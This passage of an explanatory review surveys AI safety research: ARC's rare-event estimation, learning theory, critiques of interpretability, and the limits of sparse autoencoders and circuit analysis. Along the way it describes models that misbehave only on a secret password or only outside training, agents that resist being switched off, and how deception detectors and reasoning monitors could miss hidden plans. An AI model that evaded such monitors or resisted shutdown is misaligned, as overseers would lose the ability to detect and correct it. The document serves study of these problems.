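Wu and Hilton remain interested in estimating the probability of an output without searching for an input that causes it, because a search can fail completely. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but anyone can easily estimate that code's probability by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaved only on receiving a secret password could present the same difficulty. Wu and Hilton also suggest using such estimates for models that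 behave well only in training. A developer would define a distribution that gives every possible real input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe over that distribution.

A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate, because two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, especially when a few activations are extremely large. An underestimate may hide a real failure, while an overestimate wastes the auditors' time. Wu and Hilton's experiments also dealt with single tokens, which a developer could simply block, whereas the failures people worry about would involve many tokens and perhaps a plan.

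### Explanations that compete with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a general standard for its work, the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. If sampling uses 1/ε² runs, the algorithm must satisfy

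(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · variance of the output,

on average over a range of questions about the network. With ε = 0.01 it gets the time needed for 10,000 runs. For an event that happens half the time, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error can be at most 0.005. ARC asks for a range of questions because an explanation could otherwise pass by stating the one answer required.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce the answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs checked. A sampling method would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic method would adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because it has no structural reason to extrapolate to the rest.

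Unlike almost all interpretability research, ARC's approach does not require that people be able to read the explanation, which could be as large and obscure as the network itself. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers would then judge an explanation by a test it can fail, rather than by whether a person finds it convincing.

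Matching sampling would not solve the problem of rare failures. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the standard at ε = 0.01 allows an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times the probability, so an algorithm that always output zero would pass. The Alignment Research Center expects that a method that matches sampling on every network will greatly outperform it on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit. The safety case depends on that expectation, which nobody has yet confirmed for a realistic model.

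So far ARC has worked mainly on networks with random weights. One of its methods passes statistics from layer to layer instead of running the network on sample inputs. Suppose x and y independently follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and a neuron computes ReLU(0.6x + 0.8y). The sum also follows a bell curve, with variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In deeper layers the bell curves become distorted, and the method has to track how several neurons vary together. ARC reported that the method competes with sampling in experiments on random networks, and that it had a proof sketch. It had made only partial progress on two-layer networks in which just the second layer is trained, so even small trained networks still lack explanations that meet the standard.

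*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to use the method during training if it ever works on large models. ARC would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. A second algorithm would build the explanation while the model trains, and ARC hopes this would take no more compute than the training itself. The plan also needs a formal test for catastrophe that a capable model cannot fool, and an estimator that stays accurate when a model is trained to lower the estimates.

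The Alignment Research Center (ARC) openly acknowledges the risk. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* offers intuitive reasons to expect progress on defining explanations and on checking whether a behaviour occurs for the reason an explanation gives, but none to expect progress on finding explanations that are specific enough. When a reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* questioned whether the approach could be the foundation for a universal theory of interpretability, an ARC researcher said this was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and doubted that his reply fully answered it. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the programme an "ambitious bet".

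### Are training dynamics too complicated for theory?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of how networks learn does not have to follow every weight, which may be impossible when hundreds of billions of them change at once in response to trillions of tokens. They predict a "learning mechanics" that describes averages and other coarse quantities, just as physicists can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without tracking each molecule. They also point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and error in a network, whereas scientists in most fields have to infer the equations they study.

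They see signs of such a theory in five places: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, calculations for infinitely large networks, simple empirical laws, rules for choosing training settings, and patterns that recur across very different systems. Deep linear networks, for example, are solvable, and they learn the strongest patterns in the data before the weaker ones.

One of the empirical laws is that when each training step uses the whole dataset, the curvature of the loss typically climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and hovers there. Suppose the loss along some direction is ½sw², where s is the curvature and w the distance from the minimum. A training step replaces w by (1 − ηs)w, which is closer to zero only if s is below 2/η. With η = 0.02 the limit is 100. At a curvature of 110 each step multiplies w by −1.2, so the network overshoots further every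 time. Training usually doesn't fail at that point, because the growing oscillations push the network towards regions of lower curvature. Theorists have since derived equations for this process that closely match real training runs.

| Quantity | What researchers can predict | What they cannot yet predict |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss of a large model | Its approximate value, by extrapolating from smaller models of the same family | How fast the loss will fall with size or data, from the dataset and design alone |
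| Best learning rate for a wide network | Its approximate value, from tests on a narrower and cheaper one | Why this works so well at the widths people actually use |
| Curvature of the loss | Where it settles when each step uses all the data | Why it rises in the first place in realistic networks, and how it affects what they learn |
| Order of learning | The sequence of patterns in deep linear networks | The sequence in realistic networks, for which there is no general theory |

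These results are evidence against the claim that training is too chaotic to obey any laws. The transfer of learning rates is particularly persuasive, because the rule for transferring them came from a theory of very wide networks and developers can use it to save money. The extrapolation of losses is less persuasive, since researchers found those laws by experiment and still cannot explain them. Simon and colleagues are advocates for the field, and they don't expect a theory that builds all the way up to language models soon, but they hope partial theories will be useful in the meantime.

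A more serious problem for alignment is that the table covers only coarse properties of training, not a model's goals or honesty. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they look to interpretability to connect the two, as biology connects physics and psychology. In return, theorists could work out when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as that features correspond to directions in activation space.

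Others doubt that theory is necessary, since developers have got this far largely by trial and error. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI with steam engines, which tinkerers built before anyone understood thermodynamics. As engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and engineers needed the theory to make the engines safe. The comparison supports the view that theory matters most when a technology is used in unfamiliar conditions. It gives less reason to hope that the theory will arrive in time, because thermodynamics came after the accidents.

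## The case against relying on either

Sceptics make four separate claims about this research: that it is unnecessary, that it does not work well enough, that it finds problems without fixing them, and that it gives people false confidence. They often combine these claims, but each needs a different answer. A perfect detector of hidden deception would refute the claim that interpretability does not work well enough, but it might not show anyone how to build an honest model. And if a model's written reasoning already reveals its deception, looking inside the model is unnecessary, however well that works. Most of these arguments are about interpretability. Foundational theory faces the further objection that it describes agents nobody will build.

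### Could simpler methods do the job?

In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Segerie goes through Nanda's list of benefits and, for many of them, names a more direct way to achieve the same end. Segerie recommends governance work for building trust between rival developers, and says auditors can learn how a model behaves by prompting it and grading its responses. Segerie also thought that if Google DeepMind ever announced that it had discovered deception in a model, it would most likely have found it with ordinary prompts.

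His argument about deception runs as follows:

1. An AI system near human level cannot plan a catastrophe in a single pass through its network, so it has to write out some of its reasoning.
2. If developers keep that reasoning in plain English, people can read it.
3. Reading it is far easier than interpreting activations.
4. Developers should therefore monitor the written reasoning instead of relying on interpretability.

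This approach depends on the reasoning staying readable. Segerie put the chance of this at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the idea, gave it 20%. Segerie also wanted developers and regulators to make it more likely, for example by not training models on text that other models wrote. Segerie quotes Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but Hubinger replied that the alternatives are even harder, because a model need not write out its deception legibly.

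Stephen Casper, whose 2023 series of essays Segerie draws on, makes a more general argument. He considers AI safety an engineering problem, so he thinks a tool is valuable only if it helps someone do something useful better than other tools do. An interpretability tool could pass this test by helping engineers correctly predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, change its behaviour, or replace it with a simpler program. Casper saw few tools that passed, and concluded that most interpretability research was not very productive.

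Segerie also objects to holding different methods to different standards. He cites a 2023 paper in which researchers found prompts that broke the safety training of leading models, without interpreting the models' internals. He suspects that safety researchers would have been far more excited if someone had got the same result by studying circuits.

Casper's standard is a reasonable test of finished tools, but it makes the research a poor investment only if present usefulness is a good guide to future usefulness. Richard Ngo rejected that assumption in a reply to Segerie, pointing out that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research, so one still has to examine the obstacles each programme faces. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more specific defence, saying he expects interpretability to give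 researchers new abilities that other safety methods can build on. In debate, for example, AI systems that criticise each other's arguments in front of a judge could also criticise each other's internal reasoning.

Some interpretability researchers now accept much of Casper's standard. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues want to judge findings by whether they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. This standard is slightly lower than Casper's, since a finding could meet it without outperforming a simpler method.

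### Do complex systems have parts that people can explain?

The claim that interpretability does not work well enough gets its fullest statement from Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for the website AI Frontiers:

1. A large neural network is a complex system, whose behaviour emerges from countless weak interactions among its parts.
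2. Scientists understand such systems through their large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for instance, do not track every molecule in the atmosphere.
3. Any explanation short enough for a person to use would leave out the exceptional cases, which are often where the danger lies.
4. Researchers should therefore study and control models from the top down, and should not expect to explain them mechanism by mechanism.

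The argument depends mainly on its third step. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

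But an explanation does not have to fit into a paragraph. One commenter on Segerie's essay, himself sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, described what very ambitious success would look like. Researchers could explain almost any randomly chosen part of the model so well that a network rebuilt from such explanations would perform like one trained with 90% of the original computing power. He guessed that the explanations could be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion weights, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Nobody would read it all, but people could search it for answers to particular questions. This answers the objection about length, but it would be hard to know whether a search had missed something.

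The philosophers Kästner and Crook challenge the comparison with other sciences in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They point out that life scientists do find mechanisms in complex systems, by coordinating several strategies of discovery. They agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that explaining a network piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, but conclude that AI researchers should improve how they look for mechanisms.

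The worry about exceptions also applies to top-down methods, because descriptions of large-scale patterns leave them out. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour one such method, representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units and strengthens or suppresses those that correspond to traits such as honesty. Probes and steering vectors work on much the same principle. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore arguing against reverse engineering rather than against looking inside models, and they would object less to the practical methods that Google DeepMind's team now uses.

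They also describe the field's record as more than a decade of excitement with almost no returns. Researchers who studied a neuron in the language model BERT found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated it most, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one skill in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and its explanation fitted less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. A poor record is a reason to lower expectations, but a weaker reason to expect permanent failure. As a sceptic concedes in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a new field's tools can be far from useful and still improve slowly until they are useful.

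Segerie has a different reason to doubt that listing a model's features will help. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it is good at recognising guns. Hacking and situational awareness are high-level abilities that draw on many harmless features, such as knowledge of the date or of what a user needs, and removing those features would make the model less useful. Part of the danger may also lie outside the network. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, inspecting the network will reveal only a tendency to follow recipes. *The limited upside of interpretability* goes further and argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there.

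These points count heavily against hopes of predicting everything a model will do, but less against attempts to answer narrower questions. Finding out whether a model's honesty depends on recognising a test, for example, does not require predicting how it will respond to every prompt. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a direct answer to Segerie, argues that a general critique of the field has to show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible cases. Examples in which it could fail do not establish that.

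### Seeing a dangerous thought without knowing how to prevent it

Suppose interpretability worked perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022, in an essay that MIRI now publishes in an edited version as *AGI Ruin*, that people could still die. His argument is short:

1. Researchers discover that a system of medium strength is planning to kill people.
2. That discovery does not tell them how to build a stronger system that has no such plan.
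3. If they refuse to run the system, a less careful company will build a dangerous one a couple of years later.
4. Even perfect knowledge of what the weaker system was thinking therefore does not prevent the catastrophe.

The central argument is that finding the plan does not tell developers how to build a system without it. They could keep training until the detector finds nothing, but Yudkowsky points out that this rewards thoughts that are harder to detect as well as thoughts that are better aligned. Segerie quotes a related remark by Charlie Steiner, who compares a second attempt to flipping a coin again after it lands tails. The coin may well land heads next time, but developers who do not understand why their first model went wrong will probably get the same result.

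Steiner's comparison also suggests the best reply, that interpretability might supply the missing understanding. Shah proposed using it to diagnose warning shots, which are failures that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic. The cause might be deception, a trick for scoring well, or ignorance of a relevant fact. But developers who found deception might still have no remedy for it.

Yudkowsky's third step is a prediction about how people will behave. A discovery of this kind might persuade other companies or governments to stop, although Ryan Greenblatt argues that outsiders will probably need to see misalignment in a model's behaviour to be convinced. Even if Yudkowsky is right about competitors, his argument shows that interpretability is not sufficient for safety but leaves open whether developers would be less safe without it.

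### When a bad explanation is worse than none

The claim about false confidence is different because it implies that the research can do harm. Explanations of networks are easy to believe and hard to check, and people who believe a wrong one may take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Segerie, for example, says he overestimated how much he understood after spending five hours studying induction heads. He also fears that the research speeds up AI capabilities.

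Saliency maps, a more serious case, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision, and the highlighted parts often look sensible to people. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 paper in which researchers set layers of the network to random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps cannot be showing what the network had learned. Segerie suspects that companies can benefit from similarly misleading appearances, with safety research making the race to build more capable systems look responsible.

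An explanation can cause this harm only if someone acts on it, so sceptics who also complain that practitioners hardly use interpretability tools have to say which decisions the tools are distorting. Other kinds of evidence can create false confidence too. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% on tests of misaligned behaviour could have wrongly reassured people. Researchers can catch some worthless interpretability methods by running them on randomised networks, as was done with saliency maps, and discarding those that still produce convincing results. But even when a method passes this check, its failure to find a problem does not prove that there is none, and Nanda himself argues that interpretability will not reliably find deception.

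Segerie worries most that the field supports the idea that people must first build dangerous systems and then align them. He would rather they did not build them. Ngo called this an argument against doing useful work on the grounds that it might encourage others to do bad things, and he thought such arguments are seldom right in practice.

### Theories of agents that nobody builds

Researchers have studied idealised agents for decades, but their theorems apply only to systems that satisfy the assumptions. Companies choose AI designs because they perform well, not because anyone can prove things about them. If the resulting systems do not come close to satisfying the assumptions, the results of agent foundations could be entirely correct and still have no useful application to real systems.

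Engineers routinely use idealised models, and these work well when small departures from the ideal cause small errors. Richens and colleagues' theorem has this property, but for results about perfectly rational agents, nobody knows how far a trained network is from the ideal or how much the difference matters.

Sceptics can also point to the lack of usable designs. Yudkowsky reports in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would accept being switched off but would not try to cause it, and never found one. He regards the failure as informative. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then pursue the goal, and he expects some of the reasoning that leads agents to resist correction to appear only at high levels of intelligence. If so, today's models can differ from the theorists' agents without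 telling us much about later models, and experiments on them cannot settle whether the theorists are right.

Theories of learning at least concern the networks that companies train, but their record is mixed as well. In the discussion of Segerie's essay, Ngo argued that statistical learning theory had been worse than useless for predicting the success of deep networks. He saw more promise in theories that connect networks to features of the real world, such as its symmetries. Another commenter thought even an incomplete theory would help interpretability researchers decide where to look. If it accounted for 80% of a model's behaviour, they could concentrate on the other 20%.

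### What the sceptics would fund

Few of these critics want the research to stop. Segerie's 2023 essay objected partly to how many people were working on interpretability, which was the subject of 14 of the 16 final projects at one training programme for new safety researchers. Ngo disagreed with most of the essay but accepted that junior researchers were probably giving the subject too much weight. The programme's organiser replied that the projects were mainly meant to teach engineering.

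| Critic | What they would keep | What they would rather fund |
|---|---|---|
| Segerie | Some researchers working on interpretability | Technical work for regulators, tests for dangerous capabilities, readable reasoning, public outreach |
| Casper | Tools that compete with other methods on practical tasks | Shared benchmarks, automated generation of hypotheses about mechanisms, latent adversarial training |
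| Hendrycks and Hiscott | A smaller programme of mechanistic interpretability | Representation engineering and other top-down methods |

Latent adversarial training, which Segerie also likes, alters a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model to behave well anyway. Researchers do not need to find an input that would cause the same failure. Finding one might be very hard if the model misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

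Segerie also considered conceptual work on deception more urgent than interpretability, so he was not sceptical of all theory. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that sparse autoencoders and representation engineering had made him more hopeful about interpretability and that some of his claims were now incorrect, but he stood by his view of the priorities. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. He expects that another billion dollars for AI safety research as a whole would produce mostly noise, because he thinks the field cannot recognise real progress.

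## Can people make sense of a network's parts?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain a large network mechanism by mechanism, but reverse engineers hope to list all of its mechanisms and search the list for dangerous ones. For that search to work, the listed parts would have to account for nearly everything the network does, and their meanings would have to hold on inputs nobody has examined. Two researchers analysing the same network should also find the same parts. SAEs have so far done poorly by these standards, and the best recent evidence that people can understand networks comes from researchers who went back to studying neurons.

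### What sparse autoencoders miss

Researchers can test an SAE by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measuring how much worse the model then predicts text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports this test at one layer of GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4, although the same SAE scored 98.2% on a measure that earlier studies had used.

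The two figures are compatible because the second compares the SAE's damage with the damage from setting every activation at that layer to zero, which ruins the model. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and rises to 12 with the activations at zero and to 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has avoided 98% of the possible damage, since 1 − 0.2/10 = 0.98. But loss falls slowly as developers train with more computing power. If it took ten times as much computing power to get from 2.2 to 2.0, the SAE has cancelled the benefit of nine tenths of the training.

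SAEs with more features have lower reconstruction error, but Gao and colleagues found that the error seems to approach a minimum above zero. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* calls what SAEs leave unexplained *dark matter*. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports that these errors disturb a model's predictions significantly more than random changes of the same size, so at least part of the dark matter is more than noise. Some of it could still be noise, which an auditor could safely ignore. But an auditor who checked every feature for signs of deception would not have checked any of the dark matter.

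A small reconstruction error also would not prove that an SAE had found a model's true features. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

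The features the SAEs found were almost all common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the method can work under favourable conditions. Real features are unlikely to be random directions, and the exact percentages may not carry over to language models. But the bias towards common features comes from how SAEs learn, since missing a rarely active feature adds little to the total error. SAEs can therefore most easily miss a mechanism that operates only in unusual circumstances, as a model's plan to deceive its developers might.

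### Different features from the same network

The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features in each pair and counted two as the same if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features.

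Adding more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear and accurate descriptions, so any single SAE misses features that people could have understood. The older design with a penalty on feature strengths gave more consistent results than TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs are a useful way to divide up activations but don't provide a list of the features a model uses.

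The features an SAE learns also depend on its size. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compared SAEs with between 768 and nearly 100,000 features on GPT-2 and found that the larger ones learn some features similar to those in the smaller ones and some that are entirely new. A broad feature in a small SAE may also split into several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Sometimes the broad feature remains but has gaps. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature covers that word. If a deception feature had such a gap, a monitor that relied on it would miss one type of lie, even if it worked well on others.

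Later research suggests that much of the variation is harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even though the team removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be more superficial. About 39% mentioned a fragment of a word, compared with 11% for stable features.

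Although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, as a group they covered much the same region of activation space each time, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. An auditor could therefore study the region as a whole without assuming that any single direction in it has its own meaning. Rare mechanisms would still be a concern. Unstable features were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a feature that mattered only in a few dangerous situations would barely affect an average over ordinary text.

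### Convincing features in random networks

People could reasonably trust a feature more if a clear description predicted when it was active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which words in new examples had activated the feature.

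In many cases, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Descriptions could fail the test, since scores fell close to chance when the researchers replaced each word with fresh random numbers every time it appeared. A random network has learned nothing, so its features cannot reflect learned concepts. They may instead reflect patterns in the text that survive as it passes through the network.

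Heap and colleagues did find a difference in which words activated each feature. In random networks, most features at every depth responded to one or a few words, whereas in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. SAEs therefore pick up some of what training adds, but a good description score is not enough to identify which features reflect it.

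Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check with real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, they gave every feature a random direction and never changed it. In another, training could turn each direction by at most 37 degrees from its random starting point.

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
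| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs could still learn something within a turn of 37 degrees, so they were not meaningless. The last row is still troubling, because interventions are usually stronger evidence than descriptions. If auditors found a feature that seemed to represent deception and could make the model deceive by strengthening it, they would still need to check whether a partly random SAE produces an equally convincing feature.

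### Several explanations for one behaviour

Researchers may agree on a network's parts but disagree about how those parts produce a behaviour. For example, the XOR function returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1. Circuit A computes it by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Circuit B checks whether x alone is 1 and whether y alone is 1, and returns 1 if either is true.

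| x | y | A: at least one? | A: both? | B: x alone? | B: y alone? | Result of each circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |

A network might contain two circuits, A and B, that each compute the right answer, and return 1 whenever either of them does. A researcher who deletes everything except A will find that the network still gives the right answers, and so will one who keeps only B. Each can claim to have explained the network. If the circuits produced deception, developers who found and removed only A would leave B in place, and the model would keep deceiving them.

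Researchers can also interpret the same neuron in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is x + y, where each input is 0 or 1, so the activation is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it detects whether both are 1. Looking at how later neurons use the activation rules out some interpretations, but several may remain.

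In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then counted the possible explanations of how it did so. They tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or some 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers then started from two possible algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. For every match, when they intervened on the network, its output changed as the algorithm predicted.

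The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. When the layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, though the effect faded after about four functions. A language model is much larger than these networks and also computes many more functions, so the first trend suggests more ambiguity and the second suggests less. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks may not be representative, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

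Two papers from 2026 found this problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that several circuits with different structures can support the same ability, and that even in an explanation with just three connections, none was uniquely essential. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examined groups of neurons that seemed to explain a model's answers to questions, testing every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

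Finding different circuits for the same task is less of a problem if the circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that varying the inputs for a fixed task led to different circuits that were interchangeable in function. If that is typical, it may not matter which one an auditor finds. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to analyse a model, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. In that case, two competent auditors could give a regulator different accounts of the same model without either making a mistake.

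Méloux and colleagues point out that scientists sometimes accept more than one explanation of the same thing. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Developers could likewise accept any explanation that correctly predicts what a model does and how it responds to interventions. This is reasonable only if the explanations also agree on untested inputs.

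### Neurons that turn out to be readable

Many of these difficulties come from adding a second network, the SAE. A model's neurons are already part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error and do not depend on how someone trained an SAE. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had given up on neurons because it misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce.

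The most famous example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detects pointed, V-shaped contours. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new description therefore has to explain more than cats and cars, including what the neuron ignores.

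Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that led to the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last might think the neuron detected two unrelated things. If Cammarata is right, knowing one meaning of a neuron gives a researcher a clue to the others, whereas under superposition the meanings would have nothing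 in common.

He tested the idea by retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. After he made architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were, with the same model size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were making neurons hard to interpret, the smallest versions should have been the hardest, but their neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. This is strong evidence about one family of image classifiers. Language models have to represent far more, and nobody has repeated the experiment on them in similar detail.

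### From 1.7% to 90%?

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

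The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The first is for GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model, and it counts whole neurons. A neuron with one job when positive and another when negative would not have counted as readable then, but could now count as two readable poles. The interpretation tools have also improved. The 90% figure also depends on a researcher's judgement about how many weak activations to include and how broadly to define "one job". For instance, the neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

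Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error would be only about four percentage points either way. Because the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both, but it is unclear from the figures how much each contributed. Nanda replied to Cammarata that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, that several of its examples still look mixed to him, and that it is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

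Goodfire's companion study of neurons as a basis for interpretation gives firmer numbers. As summarised by testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it makes three observations:

- Researchers can remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each word, and the loss rises by just 2.9%.
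- Most neurons have a single combination of a context in which they become active and a reason for doing so.
- Automatically written descriptions of neurons help to predict when they will be active.

In the earlier example, where ten times the computing power reduces loss from 2.2 to 2.0, the 2.9% rise in loss would be equivalent to cutting the computing power used for training by about half. That would still be far better than the equivalent cut of nine tenths for GPT-4, although the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

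Independent research supports parts of the case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used ordinary neurons to repeat a case study from Anthropic's circuit-tracing work and got similar results. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models mix fewer meanings than those in conventional models, and that the difference grows as the model uses fewer of its experts at a time. Developers now favour mixture-of-experts models because they are cheaper to run, so commercial pressure may be making neurons easier to interpret.

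But neurons are only one part of a language model. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs, which contain these neurons, are already fairly tractable. He expects researchers to need other tools for attention and for the stream of activations that carries information between layers. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an auditor might not see how a model moved information from a sign that it was being tested to the place where it chose its answer.

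### What a readable neuron can hide

Nanda's main objection is that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The descriptions "pointed objects" and "socks" would both be accurate, and neither would sound alarming. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a real mechanism could involve many more than two neurons. The work on XOR suggests that auditors may also find several accounts of how the neurons interact.

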